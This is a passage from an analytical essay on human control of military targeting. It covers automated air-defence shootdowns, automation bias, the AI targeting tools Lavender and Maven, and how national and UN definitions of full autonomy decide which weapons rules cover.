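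More recently, crews who knew even less shot down two airliners. In July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. A Buk battery normally has a command vehicle and a large search radar, but this launcher was apparently alone in a field with no connection to civilian air traffic control. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed 176 people. Iran had just attacked American bases, and commanders had warned the crew several times that cruise missiles were coming. The operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar.

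Poor training and bad orders, rather than automation, may have caused these two disasters. Nobody has established whether the Buk was in automatic mode, and Iran's statement that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile suggests the Tor was not. They are therefore better evidence that a person can lack time and information than that automation takes decisions away from people.

### The Patriots, 2003

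Automation played a larger part in the fourth case. The US Army used the Patriot in automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and officials said it had destroyed 79% of those fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the proportion below 9%. The army still grew so confident in the automatic mode that over the next twelve years it assigned less experienced soldiers to the crews and gave them less training.

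During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft, shot down in March, was a British Tornado returning from a mission. A Patriot's software classifies each object partly by how it flies and shows the result to the crew as a symbol on a screen. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed a missile was flying at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

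The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

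The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18, hit on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). Commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering crews to keep their launchers on standby. A Patriot unit then saw an incoming ballistic missile on its screens that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning to prepare them to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it launched two missiles without a further order, and they hit the F-18. The officer's order led directly to the launch, but nobody had decided to fire.

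These two shootings made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign. Although the sample was small, the army called the rate unacceptable and then required crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before each engagement. The extra human check protected pilots but kept the Patriot from doing one of its main jobs, stopping ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, said the requirement "took Patriot out of the fight" because these missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

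### Why people agree with the machine

The lieutenant who fired at the Tornado may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A single incident can't show how common the tendency is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify military aircraft in a series of pictures as friendly or hostile.

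After giving a first answer, some participants received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, described by the researchers as either highly competent or less so. They could then keep or change their answer. By comparing the two answers, the researchers could tell when someone gave up a correct identification for a wrong suggestion and when someone kept a wrong answer despite good advice.

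The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference, whether the adviser was a machine or a person. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on a new system could leave a crew with just enough knowledge to be most prone to automation bias. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Professionals might check the advice more carefully, or less carefully when frightened and tired.

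An experiment of this kind also leaves out some of the reasons soldiers have to agree with the machine. An officer who dismisses a warning of an incoming missile may die along with the crew if the warning was right, while one who accepts a false warning can at least point to what the screen showed. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that automation bias and short decision times together turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

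Reviewers find it harder still to disagree if their evidence comes from the system they need to check. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that AI might selectively give analysts information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy. A reviewer could then read everything on the screen carefully and still approve the wrong target.

### Thousands of targets

Air defence crews have to decide quickly because the threat moves quickly. Analysts who choose targets on the ground often have more time, but software can now propose so many targets that they have little time for each. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, according to six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war. The army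 had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system right about 90% of the time, and approved it for wide use. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and said they had added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval".

One person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, it would take about three years. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

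The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to inspect the system. But the denial mostly describes what the rules require, and analysts could spend 20 seconds on each name even with those rules in place. Records of how long they spent would help settle the matter, but Israel has not published any.

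Lavender, as the officers described it, is not an autonomous weapon by any of the usual definitions, because it only gave names to people who then decided. *AI Decision Support Systems*, published by the Washington AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets and more civilian harm even when a person remains formally in control. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), armed forces are introducing AI into the choice of targets and weapons, and even into judgements about how much civilian harm an attack may cause. A hurried reviewer may be able to check an address against a map, but has much less information for checking an estimate of civilian harm.

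American forces used AI on a large scale in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that the department's Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks and had sped up targeting (Stanley, 2026). Just Security quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration that Maven, with some help from a version of the chatbot Grok, was part of an effort that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

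That is one target roughly every three minutes, but each could have received more than three minutes of attention if people worked in parallel. For one person to spend a full hour on each target, the work would have needed 21 people at any given moment, or about 63 in eight-hour shifts, which the American military could certainly find. Planners had probably also studied many of the targets before the war. We therefore can't conclude much from the pace alone without knowing how many people checked the targets and what they checked.

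Congress does not seem to know how closely humans supervise AI in strikes. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* quoted Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, who was confident that there was a human in the loop during strikes. He may well be right, but the human may not have had time to notice a mistake. The question became urgent after a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 175 people, mostly children. Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible. Common Dreams reported that House Democrats then asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether the Maven AI system had helped to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Their letter is not evidence that AI chose the school.

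At a hearing on AI in warfare on 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One of the five witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, had already called the Iran war unique in the scale of its AI use and predicted that it would test the limits of protecting civilians (Feldstein, 2026, *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*). Two others came from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which both campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the panel was not a neutral sample of expert opinion.

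The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists for the record both Abraham's article on Lavender and a report on the Russian drone that killed three people in Ukraine. Apparently nobody approved the drone's choice of target, while the officers say that somebody approved every name in Gaza. A rule that only requires a person's approval would therefore address the drone but would not change how Lavender was used.

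### When a person makes things worse

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) is sceptical of giving operators more time and better training as a remedy. Davidovic points out that whether a weapon works better with a person in the loop is a matter of fact, and that for some weapons the answer may be no. A ship's defences may have to react faster than anyone can. A supervisor may not understand what a large group of drones is doing if the drones keep sharing information and changing their behaviour. If people make such a system less accurate, it is hard to defend keeping them there for safety.

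The air defence disasters only partly support Davidovic's claim, which is conditional. On the Vincennes, Aegis had the correct altitude and the crew got it wrong, but Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so taking Rogers out of the decision would not have made the ship safe for passing aircraft. A fully automatic Patriot would presumably also have fired at the Tornado. Testing the claim would mean comparing the same weapon with and without an operator, in conditions hard enough to produce mistakes.

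Davidovic also argues that testing can remove an operator's control without anyone intending it. Armed forces rightly test a weapon with the people who will use it. Suppose testers keep rejecting a correctly identified target because they mistake something next to it for a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, the testers agree with the software more often, and the results improve. Each such change makes sense, but the operator ends up approving a picture that the developers have adjusted to win approval, and will not see a real school bus if one is ever beside the target.

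This argument is a serious problem for anyone who takes an operator's approval as proof of control, almost regardless of how much time the operator has. Davidovic draws a different lesson from it than Bode and Watts would. Davidovic thinks an illusion of oversight distracts people from better ways of making weapons safe, and from cases in which they should not use AI at all, such as robots that use facial recognition to choose whom to kill.

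Davidovic's last argument concerns morality more than accuracy. An operator might approve an attack on one person who is wearing an enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a base, or might tell an autonomous system to attack anyone near the base who fits that description. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference if the information is equally good in both cases. That condition is easier to meet at the fence of a base than in a search that lasts for hours, because the operator who approves a single attack can see what the person is doing now, including whether they have dropped the launcher.

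### The trouble with the loop

In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. DiNapoli traces the idea to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a person in the loop and those without. That worked well enough for simple machines, but with more complex ones the answer depends on what one includes in the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the distance to the car in front. The Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" drones will raise the same difficulty, because a pilot will give them general instructions and they will work out the details.

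DiNapoli also complains that being in the loop requires no minimum contribution, so an officer who studies a target for an hour counts the same as one who clicks "approve" after two seconds. The concept encourages policymakers to add a person at the end of a process and neglect the people who shaped it earlier. DiNapoli cites a 2024 essay, *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"*, by Joseph Chapa, a witness at the September hearing.

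The phrase "in the loop" is still common in Congress. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published in July by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes a bill against intentionally lethal strikes "without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop". If the bill uses the same wording, the "or" could allow a strike that had someone in the loop but no meaningful oversight.

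DiNapoli would replace the loop with meaningful human control over how the Pentagon develops, selects and attacks targets, with different means contributing at different stages. Bode and Watts also want meaningful human control, but they think the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use is decisive, and that earlier work cannot make up for a lack of control then. The Patriot case supports their view. Many people had designed, tested and approved the system, and some of them knew before the war that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but their knowledge did not help a lieutenant with one minute to decide. Still, better work at an earlier stage, such as narrower criteria for what counts as a missile, might have saved the Tornado without asking anything more of the lieutenant. DiNapoli is right that such work matters, but it has to improve what happens in the attack,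 and we can't tell whether it has from a list of the people who did it.

### How one could measure control

Counting the people in a weapon's lifecycle does not measure control, because the count is the same whether or not any of them could have prevented a mistake. Bode and Watts offer a better starting point: operators need to understand how the system chooses targets, where it tends to fail, and the situation around them, and they need to be able to question the machine's choice and abort the attack. An armed force could check much of this from its own records.

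The force could log how long a reviewer has the evidence before approving a target, and compare that with how long a careful check takes. Twenty seconds may be plenty to confirm that a blip over the open sea is a missile, but it is very little time to establish that a man is a militant. The force could also record what the reviewer could see, including whether any of it came from a source other than the system that proposed the target. A reviewer who can look at fresh video has more control than one who sees only a name and a score.

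The rate at which reviewers refuse is informative too, but it is easy to misread. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The figures are invented:

| Reviewer | Targets refused | Wrong targets refused | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Checks the evidence carefully | 100 | 80 | 20 |

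The last two reviewers refuse equally often, but only one of them has much effect on who gets hurt. Even a careful reviewer would rarely need to refuse if the software were almost always right, so a very low refusal rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless.

A force could tell these reviewers apart by slipping known mistakes into the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches, with safeguards so that nobody attacks the planted targets. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto the X-rays of ordinary luggage. Such a test is harder to cheat than the other measures. If headquarters demands at least two minutes for each target, for example, a tired analyst can leave the screen open for two minutes and then approve.

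## How definitions of full autonomy decide what rules cover

A government has to say which weapons a law covers before it can make armed forces test their reviewers with planted mistakes. If "fully autonomous" means that no person is involved at any stage of a weapon's life, a ban on fully autonomous weapons covers no existing weapon, and a state that signed it could still launch a Harpy. China, Britain and France have all used definitions close to that one.

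### China, Britain and France

In 2018 China gave the Geneva talks a list of five characteristics of autonomous weapons, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce. Such a weapon must be lethal, carry out its whole task without human intervention or control, and be impossible to stop once it has started. It must also kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and learn from its surroundings so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

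A landmine comes closest to this definition. It is lethal, needs no operator, cannot be called back and explodes under anyone, but it does not learn. A Harpy is further from the definition because it attacks only radars. The Russian drones that reportedly choose their own targets are probably outside it too, since nobody has shown that they learn in flight or attack regardless of the target. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at military targets, so a ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics would add very little.

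In 2011, China's own army used a much broader description: a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Several drones used in Ukraine would fit that description, but the 2018 definition excludes any weapon that can distinguish its targets.

China's 2022 working paper kept the five characteristics but used them to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, complied with the law of war and could be suspended by a person at any time. This was an improvement, because the second category contains real weapons. But a Harpy fits neither category, since it does not learn or kill indiscriminately, as an unacceptable weapon would, and nobody can suspend it after launch, as the acceptable category requires.

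Britain's former definition required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action on that basis. This excluded every weapon that only compares sensor data with a target profile, including the Harpy and the Phalanx. The government said it had no plans to develop or acquire autonomous weapons as it defined them. The campaign group Article 36 replied that such statements could sound progressive without limiting what Britain could build.

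In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI called Britain's definition "out of step" with those of its allies, which depended on whether a person intervened. The committee recommended bringing it into line. The government declined, and later stopped using any official definition, partly because it feared that a narrow one would soon be out of date. In December 2023 another Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition.

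The government's fear of becoming out of date was reasonable. Taddeo and Blanchard wrote in 2022 that AI systems lacked the cognitive abilities in Britain's definition and were very unlikely to gain them. AI models now carry out long tasks from loosely worded instructions, and a drone running such a model might work out what a commander wanted from a spoken order. Whether it would "understand" the commander's intent is a philosophical question that a weapons inspector could not settle by examining the drone.

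France's 2016 definition required a total absence of human supervision, with no communication or control link to the military chain of command. France expected such weapons to teach themselves and to select targets independently of the criteria in their programming, and it stated that they did not yet exist. The definition excludes any weapon that a commander sends out with a target profile.

France's Defence Ethics Committee would accept those other weapons, within limits, as partially autonomous weapons. In 2022 France and six other European states proposed a similar approach in Geneva, under which states would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. The regulated weapons would include the Harpy and, if a commander set its limits, a drone like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The ban would cover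 no known weapon, so the proposal's practical effect would depend entirely on how strict the regulations were.

### The case for a narrow definition

Diplomats can have good reasons to define full autonomy narrowly. CNAS (2021) notes that the US military has already fielded weapons that automate every step of an engagement. Navies would not give up defences like the Phalanx, so a treaty that banned them would lose many of the states whose participation matters most.

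In 2017, Norway tried to solve this problem with a definition that wasn't limited to imaginary weapons. It used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that search for, identify and attack targets, including people, without an operator intervening. It excluded highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within very tight limits of space and time. That exclusion covers the Phalanx. A drone that searches a province for a week would still count as fully autonomous, and a Harpy might or might not, depending on how tight the limits have to be.

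A ban on weapons that nobody has can also be worthwhile. In 1995 the CCW states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army routinely used them. States can more easily give up a weapon before factories, budgets and careers depend on it. But engineers already knew how to build blinding lasers, and some countries were developing them. It is much less clear why any army would want a weapon with all five of China's characteristics.

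A government that wants to keep its missile defences does not need a narrow definition if the treaty regulates autonomous weapons instead of banning them all. A rule that a crew must limit where and for how long a weapon operates could apply to the Phalanx without requiring navies to remove it from their ships. The drafters in Geneva took roughly this approach.

### The draft of December 2025

*Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under this description, a weapon still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

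That addition matters because, as Moyes argues, every system that finds and strikes targets by itself needs a target profile. If a weapon didn't count as autonomous when a person had written its profile, the definition would exclude nearly everything it was meant to cover. The draft covers such weapons even though people have set the terms of the attack, which is the main factual premise of those who call full autonomy an illusion.

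The draft would have left most weapons that met the description legal, prohibiting only those whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For the others, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should make sure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission. They should also be able to deactivate it in time or give it a way to destroy or disable itself. A Harpy that ditches itself after an hour could meet the last condition even though nobody can call it back.

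The rolling text's description has a large gap. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that it would not cover AI systems that only help people choose targets. The rules would not apply to an officer who approves names from such a system's list after 20 seconds each, though the ordinary law of war still would. The text also left room for states to exclude particular types of weapon later.

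### Paragraph 25

At the experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, much of the argument was about the definition in paragraph 25. The chair's draft excluded a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or specific group of targets. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 1 September, records Norway's explanation of this exclusion. A vehicle with a known number plate would be a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group. Three named fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a group, so a weapon sent after all three would still be covered.

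This exclusion can have the odd result of leaving out a drone that spends three days searching a city for one named man and attacks as soon as it recognises his face. A person chose the target, so on Norway's reading the drone would not be a lethal autonomous weapon system under the chair's basic wording, even though nobody chose the time or place of the attack, or who would be standing next to him.

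Brazil had wanted to prevent this by requiring people to determine the circumstances of the engagement as well as the target. Britain and Norway supported wording of this kind, while the United States suggested "timing of attack". Israel objected to the chair's version, which referred to the "moment of engagement", arguing that whoever chose the target had already made the critical judgement. China objected that weapons set off by their targets have existed since the First World War, and their users never know the exact moment in advance. The requirement would therefore cover many weapons that China does not consider autonomous. Singapore added that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, only anticipate them.

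China's point about old weapons is fair, but Brazil is concerned about the drone in the city. Choosing a man as the target is a different decision from choosing to attack him while he is in a crowd.

Shortly before the report was due for adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. A specific group of targets is one that the personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the weapon is still covered. A Harpy is therefore covered, but the old anti-ship Tomahawk might not be if its crew had picked out one ship. The chair's explanation did not mention timing or circumstances.

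The chair also said that coverage depends on what a system can do, not its purpose or main function. A drone like the Altius could therefore be covered if its software allows it to attack alone, even though an operator currently approves each attack. But the exclusion for specific targets depends on what people do in a particular attack, so the same drone could be covered on one mission and not on the next. Its manufacturer could not tell a buyer in advance whether the rules would apply.

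The report the group adopted on 4 September describes a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The last phrase matters to the claim that full autonomy is an illusion because it refers only to people operating the weapon. A system can still meet the definition even though people designed, tested and bought it.

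The reference to loss of life was another compromise. Greece and Israel wanted to stress lethal force, while Belgium feared that this would exclude some weapons. The chair explained that a system with the necessary capability is covered whenever someone uses it, so a Harpy that destroys an unmanned radar should still count.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, calls the result a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final version covers components that are "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third device attack it, and they can swap roles during a battle. Sari warns that equipment nobody thinks of as a weapon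 might then need a legal weapons review. A definition that is too broad can therefore be hard to apply, while China's is too narrow to be useful.

### From a definition to an "instrument"

Support for turning the text into a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to start negotiating in 2027 and not to narrow the definition.

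The ICRC was less happy with the rules themselves. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also dropped a limit in earlier versions that allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while. A weapon might strike the bus after it has gone back to carrying civilians, whereas a tank is unlikely to become a civilian object while a drone is searching for it.

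After the report's adoption, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiations. Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that 128 countries had agreed to it. The campaign Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant human control. It also opposed using the report as the basis for a binding treaty.

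The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Jurist reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Since the CCW decides by consensus, either country could block a treaty.

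Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that early in the week most states backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a one-year deadline. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

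The expert group will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, whose publication belongs to a group critical of the states that oppose negotiations, concluded that supporters of a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. The Swiss description is accurate in that the talks continue with an agreed definition, but that definition is open to revision and no state has yet accepted a new legal duty.

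These events also give some evidence about whether narrow definitions win wider agreement. Russia and the United States joined the consensus on a fairly broad definition in September, and their reported objections in November were to negotiation and binding rules, so it isn't clear that a narrower definition would have changed their position. But they may have accepted the broad definition only because it wasn't binding, and they might dispute its wording in a treaty.

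### The Pentagon's definitions and the Senate's bill

In the United States, the definitions in Directive 3000.09 determine which weapons need a senior review. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could therefore greatly change which weapons are reviewed by changing those definitions, even if it removed no safeguards.

For example, the Pentagon could decide that an operator "selects" a target by choosing its type. The Harpy would then count as semi-autonomous and no longer need the senior review, although it would fly and attack as before. A narrower definition of "selects" could extend the review to the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classifies as semi-autonomous. Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. That seems sensible, since the current definitions already make a useful distinction between choosing a target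 and choosing a type of target.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own rules into the annual defence bill, which it approved in June. The Arms Control Association reported that the bill would turn the existing review process into law. Weapons covered by the bill would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a central database of failures and near misses. No AI could decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

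The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But a strict reading of the bill could rule out a missile that nobody can communicate with after launch, even though the directive allows such missiles. A self-destruct timer might count as a way to stop a weapon, but hardly as manual control. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

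Most of this language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also included large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced rival bills. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets as well as from launching nuclear weapons.

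O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's order by keeping people in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This may overstate the provision's effect, because the directive has never required a person to approve each attack, and writing its review into law would not by itself add that requirement. The Pentagon could also avoid the review by reclassifying a weapon, unless Congress sets the definitions in law too.

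### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same ambiguity appeared in the dispute over Claude in February 2026. Anthropic was willing to work with the military. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that American forces had used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and again on the first day of the war with Iran. But in a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He described partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, as vital to defending democracy.

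The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in using AI for illegal mass surveillance and did not want to develop autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement". He said the department wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic kept its restrictions, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

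Both sides said they did not want weapons that operate without people, but they could not agree on a contract. One reason was that the Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out. A government could hold that view even if it never meant to build such a weapon.

The other reason is that the two statements may not have been about the same weapons. Amodei objected to engagement autonomy, with people out of the loop entirely. Parnell did not define "human involvement". If the term includes designing and launching a weapon, Parnell ruled out only weapons that nobody has. If it means a person's part in each attack, Parnell ruled out weapons that the department's own directive allows. "All lawful purposes" would also include those weapons, because American law does not ban them.

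OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week. The agreement bars using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This is weaker than Anthropic's similar-sounding restriction if the relevant policy is Directive 3000.09.

### One drone under different definitions

Suppose a crew launches a drone to search a 10 km by 10 km area for enemy tanks. Its software, supplied by an AI company, compares camera images with a target profile that engineers wrote, and does not learn in flight. The drone attacks the first match without human approval, though an operator can call off the attack while the radio works. If the link fails, the drone keeps searching, and after two hours it crashes itself in a field.

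| Definition | Does it cover the drone? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No human involvement at any stage | No | A ban would not affect it |
| China, 2018 | No, because it attacks only tanks and does not learn | A ban would not affect it |
| China, 2022 | Not "unacceptable", but not clearly "acceptable" once the link fails | Unclear |
| Britain's former definition | No, because it does not understand intent | Britain's promise not to acquire such weapons would not apply |
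| France | Only as a partially autonomous weapon | France could use it within limits |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Yes | The US could field it after a senior review |
| ICRC | Yes | States could use it under strict limits |
| CCW expert report, 2026 | Yes, because the crew chose only a class of targets | No binding new rules yet |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Arguably not while an operator can stop it, but yes once the link fails | Anthropic would probably refuse to supply the software |

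Now suppose the crew first sees four tanks on a road, marks them on a screen and sends the same drone after them. This is a semi-autonomous attack under the Pentagon's definition, and the CCW report's exclusion for specific groups of targets also applies. The drone's hardware and software are the same as before, and it may still lose its link and hit the wrong vehicle.

If engineers replaced the drone's tank profile with that of a person carrying a rifle, the ICRC's proposed ban would cover it. The CCW report would not ban it, because states never added the ICRC's proposal. China's 2018 definition would still not apply, because the drone would be looking for armed people rather than killing at random. American officials would have to review the drone again because its targets had changed.

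An air force worried about jamming might instead remove the radio. Nobody could then stop the drone after launch, so it would have another of China's five characteristics but still lack two. France could still call it partially autonomous if a commander had set its area and targets. The Senate committee's bill, read strictly, would bar the US from fielding it. Anthropic's restriction would apply from launch, and Parnell could still truthfully say that people had been involved.
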